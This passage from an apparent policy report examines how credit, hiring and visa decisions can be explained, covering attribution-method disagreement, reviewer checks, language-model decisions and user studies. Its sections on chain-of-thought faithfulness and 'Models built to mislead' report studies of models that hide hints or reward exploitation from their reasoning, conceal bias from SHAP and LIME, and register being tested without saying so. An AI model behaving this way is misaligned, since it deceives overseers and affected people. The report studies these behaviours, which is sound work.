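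A disclosure duty can also take much of the choice away from the deployer. It could require the bank to choose its method and reference group before it decides any cases, use them for everyone, and record both. Approved applicants make a better reference group than all applicants, since a refused person usually wants to know what separated her from people who got the loan. The duty could also require the bank to give her at least one counterfactual based on a change she could make, and one for each fact that would reverse the decision if that fact turned out to be wrong.

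### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. When comparing explanations, most cared about which facts ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the person. Hardly any compared the numbers themselves, because different methods use different scales.

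The researchers then compared six attribution methods on four datasets and eight models. On a neural network trained on records of American criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, so facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which had twenty facts per person instead of seven. It was at least as strong for the neural networks as for simpler logistic regression.

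Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people from universities and companies to choose between conflicting explanations. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Of the fourteen participants who said they met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two would use a measure such as fidelity. These groups are small, but choosing by intuition is worrying when someone is supposed to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't.

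Some of this disagreement between methods is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a conflict between two methods is informative only if they use the same reference and treat missing facts the same way. Otherwise they calculate different quantities, which need not match. The paper also cites a mathematical result by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy every property on a short list of intuitively desirable ones, so better software will not remove every conflict.

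Newer studies of SHAP and LIME find similar problems. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, found that the two methods agreed on eight of the ten most important facts overall but ranked them differently. The rank correlation was only 0.43, where 1 would mean identical order. Owning a home outright ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. The correlation is a rough estimate because it is based on only eight facts, but the order would still matter to a bank that sends applicants four reasons.

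*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed and tested whether grouping people's exact ages into bands changed the explanations of its predictions. Engineers make such choices long before anyone asks for an explanation. Across six conditions, between 45 and 94 percent of people had a large change in their SHAP values but kept the same predicted class. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when the researchers repeated a calculation. In four of the six conditions, grouping the ages changed LIME's value for age no more than rerunning LIME did.

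Developers can train a model so that explanation methods agree about it more often, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. A bank might welcome this, since it would have fewer disagreements to explain. But two methods can agree while both leave out something important, so a regulator should not accept agreement as proof that an explanation is true.

Tests of truth can conflict as well. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established tests of whether an explanation matches the model sometimes rank the same two explanations in opposite order. This can happen even with the bank's small model. Suppose one notice gives the applicant's short time at her address as the reason for the decision and another gives her low income. A comprehensiveness test removes the named fact and measures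 how far the result moves. Her score rises by 20 points without the short time at her address and by only 5 without the low income, so the address is the better explanation on this test. A sufficiency test keeps only the named fact and measures how much of the result remains. The short time at her address does not lower her score by itself, while low income lowers it by 5 points, so income is the better explanation on this test.

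Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test has to be justified by the purpose of the explanation. They examined an American bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons and found that the form and purpose of refusal notices supported some of its choices but left others open. For an applicant who wants to know what prevented her approval, comprehensiveness seems the more relevant test, because it starts from her actual record.

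### Models built to mislead

A dishonest deployer could go beyond choosing a convenient explanation and design the model to produce misleading ones. LIME and SHAP both run a model on artificial variations of a person's record, many of which do not look like anyone real. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that this makes the methods vulnerable to models built to discriminate on real records but not on the artificial ones.

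The underlying models decided purely by race or gender. Slack and colleagues used three datasets, covering criminal defendants, crime in American communities, and German borrowers. When the disguise relied on one harmless fact, LIME ranked that fact, rather than race or gender, as most important in every test case from two of the datasets and in 91 percent of the German cases. SHAP was misled in 84 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. SHAP did somewhat better when the disguise used two harmless facts, but was still misled in about 70 percent of cases.

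Depending on the dataset, the models designed to conceal their bias in SHAP explanations decided 9 to 25 percent of test cases differently from the openly biased models they were meant to copy. Those designed to conceal it in LIME explanations matched the biased models on every test case. A harmless-looking explanation therefore does not prove that a model is free of discrimination. Slack and colleagues did not look for deceptive models in commercial use, so their results do not measure how common they are.

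Researchers have continued to look for defences, for example in *SHLIME* (2025). A regulator can also make deception harder by testing the model on realistic records, because a model that discriminates against real applicants has to use race, gender or something closely related when it processes their applications. If a reviewer changes only that fact in a real application and the decision changes, she has direct evidence that the model uses it, whatever the SHAP or LIME results.

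### Checks a reviewer can run

The CFPB warned in a footnote to *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them. The circular is one of 67 guidance documents that the Bureau withdrew in May 2025, according to its entry in the library of the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group. Lenders must still give the actual reasons for a refusal, so a careful lender will want to validate the explanations anyway.

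The reviewer may be a regulator, an expert appointed by a court, or a bank employee who did not build the model. She needs the applicant's record as the bank used it and the version of the model that made the decision, and she must be able to run that model on altered records. She does not need the source code, so the bank can keep it secret.

She should start by changing the stated facts one at a time to values typical of approved applicants and rerunning the model after each change. In the example, the score would be 85 without the missed payment, 75 with a longer time at the address and 60 with a higher income. Both counterfactuals are therefore true. Low income lowered the applicant's score, but the bank must not suggest that a raise alone would have got her the loan.

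Changing one fact at a time can miss important reasons. Suppose a missed payment and a short time at the address would each lower the score by 30 points alone, but by only 30 together. Removing either would leave the score at 55, so both would seem irrelevant. The reviewer should therefore also change facts in pairs. She should keep the altered records realistic. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a person's card balance, credit limit and percentage of credit used as a single block, because changing one without the others would create a record that nobody could have. She should also change some facts that the notice leaves out. If one of them affects the score more than the stated reasons do, the bank has probably omitted a principal reason.

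Next, she should run the explanation method several times on the same record. Any differences come from the method's random sampling. She can then make small changes to the record, such as adding ten euros to the applicant's yearly income. If the score hardly moves but the leading reason changes, the explanation is too unstable to send. If the score jumps, the model may have a threshold at that point, which the applicant would want to know about. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes consistent reasons as vital for refusal notices, and an applicant who got a different main reason each time they asked would have good grounds for complaint.

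She can also compare two methods, after checking that they explain the same score, use the same reference group and divide the facts in the same way. Krishna and colleagues offer several simple measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top facts that both explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. For the bank's applicant, the top two reasons are the missed payment and the address when the first reference applicant is used, and the missed payment and low income when the one with a short time at her address is used. Feature agreement and rank agreement are both 0.5, because the explanations share one of their two top reasons, the missed payment, and it comes first in both.

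In that case the reviewer can trace the difference to the reference applicant. If two methods still disagree with all their settings matched, at least one of them is probably estimating badly. She can then increase the number of samples or, if there are few enough facts, calculate the values exactly. None of these measures has an accepted pass mark, but a regulator could require lenders to report how often the leading reason changes and could investigate lenders with unusually high rates.

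Bordt and colleagues would object that an examiner who can run the model no longer needs the bank's explanations and should test the model directly for discrimination and other faults. That is good advice for an examiner, but the applicant cannot run the model and still needs something she can act on. The examiner's access helps her because someone can check the bank's explanation before a member of staff or a language model turns it into a letter.

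Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR and AI Act*, would limit fully automated decisions to interpretable models because, like Rudin, he considers post-hoc explanations too unreliable. His criticism applies to LIME and to Shapley values estimated from samples, but not in the same way to a counterfactual that a reviewer has confirmed, because that describes exactly what the model does with one altered record. A confirmed counterfactual covers much less than a published scorecard would, but the applicant can rely on it as long as the bank keeps the same model. A bank that cannot give its applicants even one confirmed counterfactual or a stable set of reasons should not leave the decision to that model.

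## Judge the reasons given when a language model decides

Suppose a bank uses no scorecard and instead gives the file of the applicant with one missed payment to a large language model, software that learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next word. The bank asks the model to assess whether she is likely to repay and to give reasons. The model returns "refuse" and a fluent paragraph about her short time at her address. A scorecard's reason codes come from the same points that produced the refusal, but nothing guarantees that this paragraph reflects how the model reached its decision.

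*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) cites reports that roughly 90 percent of employers already use AI tools to filter and rank candidates, though the figure is not limited to language models.

### What the name and instructions leave open

The bank could publish the model's name, its instructions and a summary of its training data. This system-level disclosure would be long, but it would not explain any individual decision. The instructions contain no cut-off score or weights for factors such as missed payments, and the developer never wrote any. Training adjusted billions of numerical settings, and the effect of one missed payment depends on all of them and on the wording of the file. Another model with the same instructions might approve an applicant whom this one refused. The summary of the training data might show that it included books and web pages, but not what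 the model learned from them about people who have recently moved.

More detailed instructions help. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had language models rate CVs on seven criteria, such as required skills and experience, and used a fixed formula to combine the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. A rejected candidate who received her ratings could see where she lost points, but not why the model had rated her experience at one level instead of the next.

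### Why one file can get different results

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. One different word early on can change everything after it, including the decision. For each file x, the bank's model therefore has a probability of refusal,

p(x) = P(refuse | x),

instead of a fixed result. Even a complete disclosure of the model could give the applicant only this probability. If it is 0.5, no fact about her explains why the bank refused her and approved someone with an identical file.

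Ul Haq and colleagues measured this variation by scoring 572 CVs seven times each with two OpenAI models. The "fit" or "not fit" label differed from the CV's most common label 5.6 percent of the time with GPT-6 Luna and 1.7 percent of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol. Shortlists varied much more. On average, a single GPT-6 Luna shortlist left out 29.6 percent of the five candidates with the best average scores, and a GPT-6.1 Sol shortlist left out 18.3 percent. Ties at the cut-off caused part of the variation in shortlists.

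A deployer can often reduce the variation by lowering a setting called temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely words. But the two OpenAI models accept only the default temperature when they reason before answering. Even a temperature of zero does not always eliminate the variation. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) ran financial tasks 16 times under each condition. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical results every time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5 percent of the time.

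Public services face the same difficulty. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had two small models rank households by need for social services. The correlation between rankings from separate runs of the same model ranged from near zero to moderate. Wording that should not matter can also change a result. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) rewrote complaints in different styles without changing the facts. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money in 3.8 percent of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3 percent with GPT-5-mini.

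Some newer products, which their makers call decision models, return probabilities for a set of answers without writing any text, so they give no reasons that anyone could examine. Ul Haq and colleagues found that one of them, Laya, gave exactly the same scores on every run. Yet adding a name or a demographic label to a CV in Laya's top five removed it from the shortlist in 12 to 24 percent of cases. Consistent scores are therefore not evidence that a model uses sensible criteria.

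### Reasons written before and after the decision

If a model writes its reason after the decision, that written reason cannot have influenced the result. For a refused loan, the model produces text that plausibly follows the credit file and the refusal. That text may be right, but it may also give a common reason for refusing loans that did not matter in this case.

Many current models also write a long reasoning text before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can influence the decision because each new word depends on the words before it. A chain of thought is faithful if it names the factors that changed the answer.

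Researchers often test this with a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer. Then they ask again, adding, for example, that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions it. The faithfulness rate is

(switches to the hinted answer in which the text mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

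Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known results in 2025, in a study by Chen and colleagues. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the study used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is complete. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to do so, but their reasoning texts mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

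Young repeated the hint test on twelve models whose settings are public and found that they mentioned the hint at rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. These rates depend partly on what researchers count as a mention. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young also found, using a keyword search, that about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgement of the hint, but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers did. This finding matters more for refusal letters because an applicant would normally receive the final answer. The bank could therefore send her an explanation that omits something in its own records.

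*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The hint might, for example, draw attention to a relevant fact that the text then reports accurately. This is a reasonable point about measuring faithfulness, but it does little to help the applicant. If she was refused because of a note from another lender and the letter doesn't mention it, she cannot dispute the note.

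The hint test also covers only influences that researchers have planted. A model that mentions every hint in an exam question may still fail to mention that an applicant's postcode affected its decision. Researchers also have nothing to measure when a model ignores the hints.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning text

A developer could try to improve reasoning texts by penalising bad ones during training. Google did this by accident, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts, which earn a good score without properly doing the task, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

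*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on the same run, which found that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26 percent, so the model had not become more honest or better behaved. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning text, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released, so the percentages do not describe Gemini 4.

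Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and gave the run as an example of why. Legislators should be careful for the same reason. A law that made deployers send reasoning texts to every refused applicant would give developers a motive to train models to write texts that look acceptable, and auditors would then learn less from them. Requiring deployers to keep the original text for a regulator or court would be safer.

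Even without such pressure, a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning text than an earlier model.

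### Compare the stated reason with what changes the result

A reviewer can test a reason without relying on the model's own account. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) proposes finding out which concepts in the input have the greatest effect on a model's answers and comparing them with the concepts that its explanations mention. For a credit decision, the reviewer would alter one fact at a time, as with any other model, but she would have to run each version many times. She might get these results for the applicant:

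| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Her real file | 90 |
| No missed payment | 35 |
| Income above 35,000 euros | 70 |
| More than five years at the address | 88 |

The model's paragraph gave her short time at her address as the main reason. But a longer time there reduced refusals by only two, and two sets of 100 runs on the same file commonly differ by about four by chance. The missed payment had by far the largest effect, so the paragraph gave the wrong main reason. The reviewer could easily have missed this with only seven runs per version.

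Studies of lending suggest that banks can use a language model to put checked reasons into words, but should not let it choose the reasons. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) compared two ways of using language models to explain credit risk models. When given a ranking of the facts by importance, for instance from Shapley values, the language models could present it in readable form. When they had to infer the ranking themselves, it generally matched the credit model poorly.

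The model may also be poor at making the decision. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) tested four small language models on loan repayment and found AUCs of only 0.591 to 0.669. A larger or specially trained model may do much better. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) trained a model for mortgage approvals that came close to the accuracy of strong tree-based models. Underwriters and prospective customers found its explanations clearer and more trustworthy than those of a version without this training, and preferred them. Their preference does not show that the explanations were true, and a false explanation could do more harm if it is convincing.

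In hiring, a reviewer can at least look for contradictions in a model's record of its decision. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 CVs and found records in which the decision, the assessment of each qualification and the stated evidence did not agree. In one record, the model marked a requirement as unmet although the evidence quoted beside it showed that the candidate met it. Almost all the new contradictions appeared where someone had manipulated the model into reversing its decision. They note that a consistent record would not prove that the explanation matches the model's internal reasoning.

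### When the model only writes the letter

Sometimes fixed rules make the decision and a language model only explains it. The reasons are then exact, but a letter can still mislead by leaving some out. On the bank's original scorecard, the applicant would fall short of the cut-off even without her missed payment, so a letter that named only that payment would be true but misleading.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how often a correct reason for a decision can mislead someone who acts on it. It covered 20 language models and seven sets of rules, including American rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. A model correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit, but a family that reduced them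 and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

Arunkumar V counts an explanation as useful if changing some of the facts it names could reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. If several independent rules each block an application, the explanation must include at least one changeable fact for every rule. In six of the seven rule sets, a single reason, even a correct one, was not enough to make an explanation useful in at least 95 percent of the refusals that had several reasons.

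When an application was refused for several reasons, checking whether the stated reasons were correct separated useful explanations from useless ones no better than chance (AUC 0.49). The most advanced models gave useful explanations in 92 to 99 percent of these cases, although they did worse when four or more reasons applied. Asking for every rule that blocked the application helped the weaker models. An agency that uses fixed rules can avoid most of the problem by having its own software list every unmet condition and using the language model only to rephrase the list.

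### What interpretability research can show

Interpretability research studies the calculations inside a model, so it could in principle explain a decision without relying on anything the model writes. One method, circuit tracing, identifies internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts and maps how they influence one another as the model produces a single answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to add 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced the correct answer, 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one, but it had not used that method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations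 people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. When deciding loan applications, a model could similarly learn from lenders' letters how people justify a refusal, but reach its decisions in some other way.

The methods have improved since. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal state in words and a second to reconstruct that state from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had registered that it was being tested but had not written this. They also revealed traits the model had inferred from context, such as a user's gender or occupation. An auditor might use this method to discover that a lending model had registered the gender of an applicant it refused. She would still have to find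 out whether gender affected the refusal. She would also need to confirm the descriptions by other means, because the training does not explicitly reward faithful ones.

Other researchers have returned to neurons, the small units that make up these models, which many had considered too tangled to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026) found that people can concisely describe what neurons do and predict when they will respond. Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026) studied what each neuron adds to the output. They used the "J-lens", a technique that Anthropic introduced in July 2026, according to Bergmann (*What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, 2026). A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a model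 usually spreads a fact over many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts. These findings make a readable account of a single answer more plausible, although a list of related concepts does not yet give the reason for a refusal.

A developer can also build a language model to be easier to explain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model designed to show users which parts of the input mattered for any output, which concepts were responsible and which training data the output came from. The model scores the relevance of each piece of the input and each concept. Of these approaches, this comes closest to what a refused applicant needs, although a score for "missed payment" would not tell her whether the bank would have approved her if she had not missed a payment.

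The methods still cover few of the cases that matter to her. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traced why small models failed at realistic tasks. On one benchmark, only about 55 of 265 failures (20.8 percent) were clean enough to analyse, and the inputs averaged just 54 tokens (words or parts of words). A CV or a year of bank transactions is far longer, and the computation needed for detailed tracing rises steeply with length. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its priorities from fully understanding models to work that can help with safety in the near term, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. A specialist investigating one serious incident can justify effort that a bank could not put into every refusal. A bank that rents its model over the internet would usually also need the developer's help, because it cannot access the model's internal calculations.

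### What a deployer can truthfully say today

A deployer can tell the affected person that a language model took part, which version it used, what instructions and data it received, and what a member of staff did with the output. It can report how often the model reached the same result on repeated runs and how that changed when the reviewer altered particular facts. For the bank's applicant, an honest letter might say:

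> A language model assessed your application using the enclosed instructions and data. When we ran it 100 times on your file, it recommended refusal 90 times. Without the missed payment, it recommended refusal 35 times. We do not know exactly how the model weighed the facts.

The bank should not promise in the letter that it would have approved her without the missed payment, because the model would still have recommended refusal about one time in three. It should present the model's own paragraph as the reason for the decision only if tests like these support it. European law requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and American lenders must give the actual principal reasons. If no fact or combination of facts makes a clear difference, the bank has no reason it can honestly give and should not rely on the model's recommendation.

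The bank could explain much more of its decision if it used the model only to extract the applicant's income, time at her address and missed payments from her documents, and then used a published scorecard to decide. She could check the three values against her own papers and redo the sum. An employer cannot reduce a CV to three numbers so easily, but it can have the model rate each requirement separately and quote the passage it relied on, so that a recruiter or the candidate can spot a qualification the model missed.

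## Test whether people understand what they are given

A bank can publish an accurate scorecard or send a confirmed counterfactual that applicants still don't understand. The only way to find out whether they can recalculate their score, or spot a fact that a model missed, is to test the document on people. Researchers have run many such tests, but they often use "understanding" for four different outcomes: feeling informed, trusting the system, predicting what it will do, and successfully contesting a wrong decision.

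Prediction is the best evidence of understanding, because someone who knows how a rule works can say how it will apply to a new case. Feeling informed and trusting the system don't show understanding, since an empty explanation can produce both. Contesting a decision is harder to classify, because the outcome also depends on legal help and on whether the applicant can prove their case. Tests should still measure it separately, because many disclosure duties exist to make contesting possible.

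### Feeling informed

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants looked at charts meant to explain AI systems, with and without an explanation written by a language model. With the written explanation, their average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their average trust rating rose from 3.76 to 4.01. These ratings do not measure whether participants read the charts correctly.

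Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested how far such ratings can mislead. They asked 189 people in the United States at what age imaginary people should start claiming their Social Security pensions to receive the most money in total. During a practice round, a third of the participants got no explanation of the right answers, a third got useful explanations, and a third got empty ones that told them nothing new. Everyone then worked through ten new scenarios without help.

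People given useful explanations made smaller errors than those given empty ones, and earned higher bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups. Empty explanations had no measurable benefit over no explanation, yet participants found them as satisfying as the useful ones. If a bank only asked applicants whether they were satisfied with its refusal letter, an empty letter might be rated as highly as a useful one.

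Taking a test can make people more realistic about how well they understand something. Shymanski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding after being tested on it. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of software that makes recommendations to groups, collected these ratings before and after a six-question test. A bank could do the same with a draft letter. A large drop in the ratings would suggest that the letter gives readers false confidence.

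### Trusting the system

The experiment that comes closest to comparing system-level disclosure with decision-level explanation measured trust. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) used two scenarios: a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explaining the algorithm affected trust more than making it accessible did. Some of the added trust extended to the human decision-maker, but the effects were not consistent across scenarios.

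*A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China. Explanations raised trust again, but this time access also affected trust. The entry for *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* in FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists the outcome as mixed.

These experiments support the claim that explanations reassure people more than disclosure does, but not that explanations serve them better, since people may be reassured for poor reasons. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, concluded from two experiments, the second with 1,005 participants, that an explanation in any form strengthened trust. They suggest that people may respond to the effort a government makes to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains. But Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone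 and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, found no apparent influence of explainability on trust in a study of 1,921 people from 20 countries.

The amount of detail and the result a person gets also matter. In a 2016 experiment, René Kizilcec varied how much he told students in an online course about the procedure that turned their classmates' assessments into a grade. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the procedure less, unless they were told how it worked. When they were given still more detail, their trust fell again. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of information did not affect trust. A refused applicant resembles the disappointed students, so a bank will learn little from testing its notice on people who have just been approved.

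Raising trust is also the wrong goal if the system is bad, because an honest explanation of an unjust rule should reduce people's trust. Researchers who want to use trust as a measure should show people both a sound system and a faulty one, and check whether the notice helps them tell the two apart.

### Predicting what the system will do

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes a more direct test. Participants with at least a high-school education received a set of facts and a model small enough to calculate by hand. They had to work out the model's output, then do so again after one or more facts changed. Someone who guessed would be right half the time.

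| Model | Correct on the original facts | Correct on the changed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 of 930 (77%) | 719 of 930 (77%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 of 930 (64%) | 579 of 930 (62%) |
| Neural network | 556 of 930 (60%) | 499 of 930 (54%) |

The disclosure gave every participant enough information to get the right answer, so by the settlement test it settled every case. Yet nearly a quarter of the answers were wrong even for the decision tree. A scorecard's whole-number points should be easier to add than the weights of a logistic regression, but a legislator should not assume that nearly everyone will add them correctly.

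*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger set of experiments, with 3,800 participants in all, on what people gain from seeing inside a model. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. A control group had no model to help them. The others had a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and either saw its formula or did not. The researchers built the two models to give practically the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

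Participants first guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-fact formula guessed best, and those who saw the eight-fact formula guessed worst, behind even the people who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned to compare the eight-fact and no-formula groups, but they found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices. Publishing a long formula can therefore leave people less able to predict the result than publishing nothing.

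The experiment also tested whether people notice a model's mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula, and therefore the reason for the mistake, stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. Participants with no model gave lower estimates than any group that had one.

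The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In a third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before seeing a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In a fourth experiment, a short text pointed out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

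These participants were like employees using a model's advice, rather than people refused because of it. The results are therefore most relevant to duties such as Colorado's, which requires a human reviewer to understand the principal factors behind a refusal. A regulator could ask reviewers to record their own assessment before seeing the software's, and ask deployers to flag unusual files.

Other research on people who work with automated systems is more favourable to transparency. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency made operators considerably more accurate and somewhat faster. It also made them depend more on the automation, which helps as long as the automation is right. In *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020), even experienced participants missed some mistakes, and being able to trace a decision was not enough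 to prevent wrong ones. A refused applicant has a stronger motive to look for mistakes than a busy employee, but she usually sees only one case and has nothing to compare it with.

### What readers add to an explanation

People can read an explanation correctly and still draw a conclusion that it does not support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that assessed requests for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how the model's score would change with one of its inputs. They generally understood what each explanation contained, but when the researchers asked about something an explanation did not contain, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. Some, for example, used features of the curve to judge how important that input was. An applicant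 who reads a Shapley value as the number of points she could gain makes the same kind of mistake.

Giving the participants more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct such mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then designed a chatbot that pointed out what the current explanation could not show, and why, before offering another that answered the question. In an online study with 316 participants, this significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. The bank could give part of this help in a printed notice by writing beside the Shapley values: "These figures do not show how many points you would gain by changing one fact."

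### Contesting a wrong decision

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that many authors want explanations to help people contest decisions, but few have spelled out what this requires. Some of the most useful information may not be an explanation. For instance, an applicant who knows that the model was very uncertain about her could argue that the bank should reconsider. If an employee made the final decision, the applicant also needs to know how the employee used the model's recommendation.

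*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that common explanation methods, including counterfactuals and LIME, are of limited value for contesting decisions. To overturn a refusal, an applicant needs grounds for calling it wrong, such as an error in her record whose correction would reverse the decision.

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about automated decisions from 2012 to 2025 and recorded what explanation the affected people had received, how much evidence about the system they had obtained, and whether they succeeded. Success included a settlement of at least 50,000 dollars or a regulator's formal finding against the organisation. Among the 120 cases that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some evidence and in 1 of the 11 where they had none.

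The quality of the explanation made no visible difference.

| Explanation received | Successes with evidence | Successes without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specific factors with weights, thresholds or amounts | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| General categories of factors | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None, or only a description of the procedure | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

(Stewart's figures are not entirely consistent. This breakdown contains 13 finished cases without evidence instead of 11.)

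These figures cannot show that evidence causes people to win. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in strong cases, as Stewart acknowledges. Stewart also classified all the cases alone. A borderline case counted as having partial evidence if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases can usually do. The measure of evidence therefore partly reflects how strong the case was. Few refused applicants reach a court or regulator.

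The cases show that a detailed explanation is not enough if the person cannot check it. CK, the customer whom the Austrian phone operator refused, could not check the credit agency's statement that her data had "equal weighting". Even with full evidence about an online platform's algorithms, people lost six of the cases because American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

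Stewart proposes letting affected people test the system themselves. After a refusal, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of her record and see how the result changed, without learning how the model works. In one invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 where the cut-off is 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. The applicant could investigate whatever she found suspicious, whereas a counterfactual explanation is selected by the decision-maker.

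### A transparent system that applicants could not follow

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications by complexity, and the system does well on many of the usual measures of transparency. The software can find an applicant eligible, but only officers refuse applications. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares what the department published about the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

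The department had published an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the standard questionnaire that Canadian agencies complete for such systems. It contained 65 questions about risk, nine of which invited a long answer, and 41 about measures to reduce risk. The assessment rated the system's overall impact as moderate but its effect on individuals' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". In a published review, the National Research Council identified the model as a decision tree and praised its transparency. The Council recommended experimenting with more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

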